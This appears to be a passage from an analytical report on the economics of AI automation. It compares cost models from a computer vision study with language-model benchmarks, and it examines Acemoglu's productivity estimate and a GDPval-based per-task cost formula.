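### Fixed costs and the pace of adoption

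Thompson and Li have since helped to develop the same idea into a general theory. In *AI and Scale*, Lashkari, Li and colleagues (2026) treat training or fine-tuning a model as a fixed cost for each task, so whether AI is cheaper than workers depends on how much of the task a firm does. Applying the theory to computer vision, they find that scale accounts for about 63% of the variation between tasks in AI's advantage over labour. The share was roughly three quarters in the March 2026 draft, so the figure depends on modelling choices.

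Lashkari and colleagues' model, unlike an exposure score, estimates when automation will happen. Starting from American data for 2023, they project that automation with computer vision will reach 23% of firms by 2035. (This matches Svanberg and colleagues' 23% of exposed compensation only by coincidence.) Because large firms adopt first, those firms would employ 60% of workers, though most of these workers would not necessarily do vision tasks.

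The projection relies on computing becoming cheaper. In MIT Sloan's *Scale makes firms’ automation efforts worth the investment* (November 2026), Thompson says most uses of AI still need a lot of customization. Since computing was the smallest cost in Svanberg and colleagues' model, adoption could take longer than projected if the other costs fall more slowly than computing costs.

### Putting cost into the definition

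At least one recent exposure study takes cost into account. Garg, Crosta and Baier (2026), in *Global Automation Atlas*, count a task as exposed only if current technology can take over a meaningful share of it at sufficient quality, reliability and "effective cost". They had a language model apply this definition to 18,797 O\*NET tasks in each of 124 countries, covering robots and ordinary software as well as AI. The exposed share ranges from 3.3% of tasks in South Sudan to 61.6% in China. In low-income countries, 43% of the ratings changed from exposed under American conditions to not exposed under local ones.

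Garg and colleagues also record separately whether technology would replace workers or assist them. They consider both plausible for roughly half of the exposed tasks and expect the outcome to depend on how firms organise the work. This supports Felten and colleagues' decision to keep their score neutral between replacement and assistance.

Including local conditions seems to make the scores more useful. Doing so improved predictions of how many firms use AI in 19 of 23 European countries, with each country left out when the researchers fitted the prediction model. But Garg and colleagues don't calculate what any system would cost. They use a language model to rate whether automation makes economic sense under typical conditions in a country, so a bakery with five bakers gets the same rating as a national chain.

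## Do the computer vision findings carry over to large language models?

The cost test carries over to large language models, but the 23% figure does not. A firm still has to compare the full cost of using AI with the cost of its workers. Most of the cost of using computer vision is fixed, because each firm builds its own system. A provider has already built the language model, so much of the remaining cost is for checking and correcting the output, and this cost grows with the amount of work.

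### Why Svanberg and colleagues expected similar results

Svanberg and colleagues wrote that the economics in their paper would be "broadly applicable" to other kinds of AI, including language models. Their cost model is already based on a firm adapting a foundation model, so the arrival of ChatGPT didn't in itself contradict it. They expected firms to keep paying to adapt language models, because a general model lacks information about a firm's own products. They also argued that it quickly becomes very expensive to make any AI system more accurate.

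Brookings calls this adaptation the "last mile" and says that vision models are enough like language models to have similar economic effects. It doesn't test that claim and acknowledges that researchers did not yet understand the economics of language models well.

Svanberg and colleagues conceded some differences. Language models generalise across settings much better than vision models, perhaps because more text is available for training and because they make better use of unlabelled data. Fine-tuning data should also be cheaper, since many firms already hold years of e-mails, customer support chats and internal documents. The saving matters because images were one of the largest costs in their computer vision estimates. But they had no estimate of how many language tasks need no fine-tuning, and left that question to future work.

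### Can general models do without fine-tuning?

Svanberg and colleagues thought foundation models were unlikely to replace specialised ones entirely, partly because providers lack the data for specialised tasks. One manufacturer in their case studies wanted a system to identify its proprietary parts from customers' photographs of broken parts. No provider was likely to have labelled pictures of that firm's products, let alone every firm's. They also expected progress in foundation models to slow as training costs rose.

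The slowdown has not happened with language models. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), including Thompson and two others who worked on the vision study, tested 41 language models on about 12,000 written examples of tasks from O\*NET. People with experience of each job gave more than 60,000 ratings on a scale from 1 to 9, where 7 or more meant that a manager would accept the work without edits. Across all models, 60% of responses reached that level, and 27% got a 9, which meant the work was better than an average worker's.

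For tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from roughly 60% in spring 2024 to more than 70% in the third quarter of 2025. The success rate fell only slightly with task length, by about 7 percentage points for each tenfold increase. If the trend continues, the best models will succeed on 88–97% of attempts by 2030, though Mertens and colleagues treat this as an upper bound because progress could slow.

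These results suggest that general models can already do a lot of written work without a firm building anything. They don't apply to all work, since the researchers kept only tasks where GPT-4 estimated a language model would save at least 10% of the time. A written example also can't show how well a model handles information that only one firm has.

There is less evidence about images. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had professionals compare AI output with work by experienced people in 44 occupations. Some tasks involve photographs, video or engineering design files. The researchers work at OpenAI, which makes some of the models they tested. Graders rated work by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 as good as or better than the expert's in 47.6% of comparisons. When the researchers told GPT-5 to turn its slides into images and inspect them, the share of PowerPoint files with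 glaring formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%.

General models can therefore do some visual work without special training. But GDPval leaves out physical tasks and doesn't measure how accurately a model spots a cracked part or a spoiled ingredient. The manufacturer might now be able to send a general model its catalogue and the customer's photograph, but GDPval doesn't test that either.

Firms still have to supply their own information, even if they put it in the prompt instead of training a model on it. GDPval's prompts give the full context of each task. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut them to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find certain data, GPT-5 did worse.

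*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) found a similar problem among Anthropic's business customers. Complex tasks tended to need long inputs, and some firms may have to reorganise their records at considerable cost before a model can use them. A sales strategy, for example, may depend on what account managers know but have never written down. Svanberg and colleagues were right that private information would remain an obstacle, but fine-tuning is no longer the only way to give a model that information.

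### One model for the whole economy

The best argument against applying the 23% to language models is Svanberg and colleagues' own figure of 88% for vision systems shared across the whole US economy. Language models are already shared this way. Providers pay to train each model, then charge customers across the economy by the token (a word or part of a word) or by subscription.

Language models may have an even greater cost advantage than that scenario suggests. The 88% figure is still based on a separate vision system for every task, whereas one language model can draft letters, write code and summarise contracts. Its provider can spread the training cost over many tasks as well as many firms. In MIT CSAIL's *Rethinking AI's impact*, a press release about the vision study, co-author Martin Fleming suggested that companies selling AI-as-a-service at scale might emerge in the years ahead,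 though companies were already selling language models this way.

However, 88% isn't a good estimate for language models either. It is based on the wages and system costs of vision tasks, and it leaves out what each customer spends to adopt a shared system. A firm using a language model may have to connect it to its software, organise its records, check the output and correct mistakes. Connecting the model is largely a fixed cost, which still favours large firms, but checking every answer costs small and large firms about the same per task.

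### Acemoglu's 4.6%

The choice between these figures matters for forecasts of economic growth. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, the economist Acemoglu (2024) estimated how much AI would raise US productivity over ten years. He started with GPT-4's ratings from Eloundou and colleagues, and counted a task as exposed only if AI could affect more than half of its activities. Weighting occupations by their total wages, he put the exposed share of the economy at 20%. He then multiplied this by the 23% from the vision study:

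0.20 × 0.23 = 0.046, or 4.6% of all tasks

Svanberg and colleagues' 23% figure estimates what was attractive to automate at the costs of the time, and their projections for later years are higher. Acemoglu misreads it as the share of vision-exposed tasks that firms can profitably automate "within 10 years". In a footnote, he explains that he left falling costs out of his main estimate because cheaper computing doesn't reduce all other costs in proportion. That is a good reason to expect costs to fall more slowly, but using 23% for the whole decade means assuming either that they don't fall at all or that firms take ten years to act on savings already available.

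Acemoglu is more open about applying a vision result to other kinds of AI. He writes that this is "not an innocuous step" and that he had no other source for such an estimate. But the 23% is also about replacing workers with systems that firms build themselves, while his estimate of the savings comes from three experiments in which AI assisted people. Two of them used existing products, GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT. With ChatGPT, people finished short writing tasks 40% faster, and no employer had to build a system. The cost of a custom camera system is little guide to whether such help is worth paying for.

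Acemoglu concluded that AI would raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, by no more than 0.66% over ten years. Keeping the rest of his calculation but changing the 23% gives:

| Source of the share | Exposed tasks worth automating | Share of all tasks | Productivity gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm builds a standard vision system | 23% | 4.6% | 0.66% |
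| Each firm builds a bare-bones system | 49% | 9.8% | 1.4% |
| One system per task for the whole economy | 88% | 17.6% | 2.5% |

All three shares come from computer vision, so the table shows only how sensitive the estimate is to the choice of share, which can change it almost fourfold.

*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, calls the multiplication a good starting point and doesn't object to the use of a vision figure. It mainly criticizes Acemoglu for leaving out other ways AI could raise productivity, such as improving work that machines already do, creating new products and speeding up science. It also calls it strange to assume that exposure estimates and experiments based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 will hold for ten years. The second objection looks strong, given how much the models Mertens and colleagues tested improved in little more than a year.

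Acemoglu acknowledges that gains from new tasks could exceed the savings in existing ones, and he asks readers to treat his numbers as suggestive. The version he published in *Economic Policy* in October 2024 still uses the 23% as a ten-year figure.

### The price of an answer and the cost of a finished task

GDPval shows why a very cheap model may save a firm only a little money. Patwardhan and colleagues considered an expert who tries the model once, reviews the result and does the task alone if the result isn't good enough. The expected cost is:

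Cost = *M* + *R* + (1 − *w*) × *H*

Here *M* is the price of the model's output, *R* is the cost of the expert's review, *w* is the share of tasks on which the model beats the expert, and *H* is the cost of having the expert do the whole task. For GPT-5, *w* was 39%. Its output was 474 times cheaper than the expert's work, which implies that *M* was about 76 cents.

| | Average cost per task |
|---|---|
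| GPT-5's output | $0.76 |
| Expert's review | $86 |
| Redoing the 61% that fall short | $220 |
| **Total with GPT-5** | **$307** |
| **Expert working alone** | **$361** |

The saving is about 15% if the expert tries the model once, and about 39% if the expert keeps asking for new attempts until one is good enough. With GPT-4o, an older model that won 12.5% of comparisons, trying the model once costs more than not using it. By this formula, a model has to win about 24% of the time to cover the cost of review.

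The calculation probably understates the savings. It treats any work worse than the expert's as useless, but other experts who re-examined GPT-5's losing entries most often called them acceptable but weaker. It also leaves out the time that firms already spend reviewing human work. On the other hand, it omits the cost of disastrous mistakes and the time an expert needs to write a detailed prompt. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which uses the same 220 tasks, records the time experts spend on prompting, as well as on waiting, reviewing and correcting, when they use AI.

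The price of language model output is falling extremely quickly. Epoch AI measured how fast the price of reaching particular scores on six benchmarks fell over three years. The price of matching GPT-4's performance on a set of PhD-level science questions fell by a factor of 40 each year.

How fast prices fall varies a lot with the benchmark and the score. Epoch AI found falls of 9-fold to 900-fold a year, but the fastest came in the last year it studied and may not continue. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites research that found a fall of only about 3-fold a year on one mathematics test. Even that is faster than the 50% annual fall in Svanberg and colleagues' most rapid scenario. In an article by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy about the vision study, Thompson called a fall of 20% a year "rapid".

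Yet even a 40-fold fall in the price of GPT-5's output would lower the $307 cost by only 74 cents. Cheaper AI matters more if firms use the savings to get better work. Brookings points out that the same progress can be described as equal performance for less money or better performance for the same money. If a model won 70% of comparisons instead of 39%, the cost in the example would fall to about $195, even if the price of its output and the review time stayed the same. GPT-5 is more than a year old, so current models probably save more than the table shows.

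The distinction between price and full cost also helps explain why businesses used Claude more for expensive kinds of work. In an Anthropic study, Appel and colleagues examined a million requests that businesses' own software sent to Claude in August 2025. Computing and mathematical tasks cost over 50% more than sales tasks but were far more common. When the researchers compared otherwise similar tasks, a 1% higher cost went with 0.29% less use, so a 10% price cut would increase use by only about 3%. They call this analysis preliminary, and it compares different tasks rather than tracking what happens when prices change.

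This is weak evidence against Svanberg's argument that cost matters, because the study measured only what customers paid Anthropic, which may be a small part of what the work cost them. It also covered only businesses that already used Claude, so it left out any that had decided integration was too expensive. The same data do weaken the idea that language models only assist people, since in 77% of the requests businesses handed Claude a task rather than working on it jointly. However, Anthropic couldn't see how much the businesses checked the results afterwards.

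In *We lead MIT's FutureTech program on the economics of AI*, Saccocio and Thompson (2026) accept that a general-purpose language model is far cheaper to start using than a custom vision system, which lowers the fixed-cost barrier. They attribute much of the remaining cost to reliability and review. In the ratings by Mertens and colleagues, about two thirds of the best models' work was usable without changes. That average could mean that a model always succeeds at some tasks and fails at others, or that it sometimes fails at every task.

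Saccocio and Thompson argue that, in either case, firms have to find out where they can trust the model and pay people to check its work or do the rest. They say that getting from "usually right" to "reliably right" is often the most expensive step, but they don't estimate its cost, which could differ greatly between the two cases. If a model always succeeds at certain tasks, a firm can identify them once and then stop checking, and a large firm can spread the cost of that testing over more work. If the model sometimes fails at every task, the firm has to keep paying for review.
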